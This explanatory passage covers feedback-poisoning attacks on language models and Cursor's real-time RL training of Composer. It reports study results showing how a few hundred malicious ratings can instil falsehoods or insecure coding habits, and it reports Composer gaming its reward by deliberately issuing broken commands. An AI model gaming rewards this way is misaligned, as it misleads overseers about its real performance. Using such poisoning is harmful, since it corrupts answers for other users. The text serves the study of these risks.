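Retraining a language model on user feedback lets one customer change the answers that other customers receive. It isn't test-time adaptation in the strict sense, because the update comes later and uses ratings as well as inputs. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulates an ordinary user who can only write prompts and rate the answers. The user gets the model to state a falsehood some of the time and approves the falsehood whenever it appears. The provider later trains on these ratings together with everyone else's.

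When 200 of 2,000 ratings were malicious, a model with 7 billion parameters chose a false statement about an invented animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 5% before. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed. In a test with false financial news, 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 benign ones raised the rate of false choices from 34% before the attack to 73%.

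So the number of malicious examples mattered more than their share, unlike in the attacks on image classifiers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the malicious ratings all push the model in the same direction, while ratings on other subjects barely counteract them. Benign images in a TTA stream do counteract the malicious ones, because they belong to the same few classes. If the suggestion is right, a provider can't rely on a large user base to cancel out one determined user's ratings, at least on obscure subjects that few others rate.

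The attack was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers. At the usual amounts of malicious feedback, it reverted to its earlier answers about the animal and the financial news. Even with 5,000 malicious ratings out of 10,000, only 16% of answers contained the falsehood. Insecure programming habits were easier to instil, and with 200 malicious ratings, 60% of the model's programs contained the chosen flaw. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is probably because training only had to make the model favor an insecure pattern it had already learned. They also say that a second training method, DPO, gave comparable results, but under DPO the model gave the false answer to only about 11% of multiple-choice questions.

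At least one company updates a shared model from its users' behavior within hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its programming model Composer. The company turns users' reactions to the model's work into rewards, adjusts all the weights, evaluates the new version and releases it, as often as every five hours. Cursor also uses users' acceptances and rejections to train its code suggestion model, which handles over 400 million requests a day. The company calls this approach unusual.

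Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to exploit flaws in its rewards. At one stage it deliberately issued broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because training discarded attempts with broken commands and so never penalized them. The researchers fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. They report no test with malicious users.

The evaluations before each release should catch a general loss of ability, such as the collapse in mathematics that Khattar and colleagues observed. They are less suited to catching a narrow change like the insecure habit in Hillel and colleagues' experiment, which left general ability intact. Each Composer update draws on billions of tokens, so a single user's share would be tiny, and an attacker would have to accept and reject real code changes convincingly. Whether a few hundred consistent reactions could still shift such a model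 is untested. If they did, the company could return to an earlier version, but it would first have to notice the change and identify which release introduced it.
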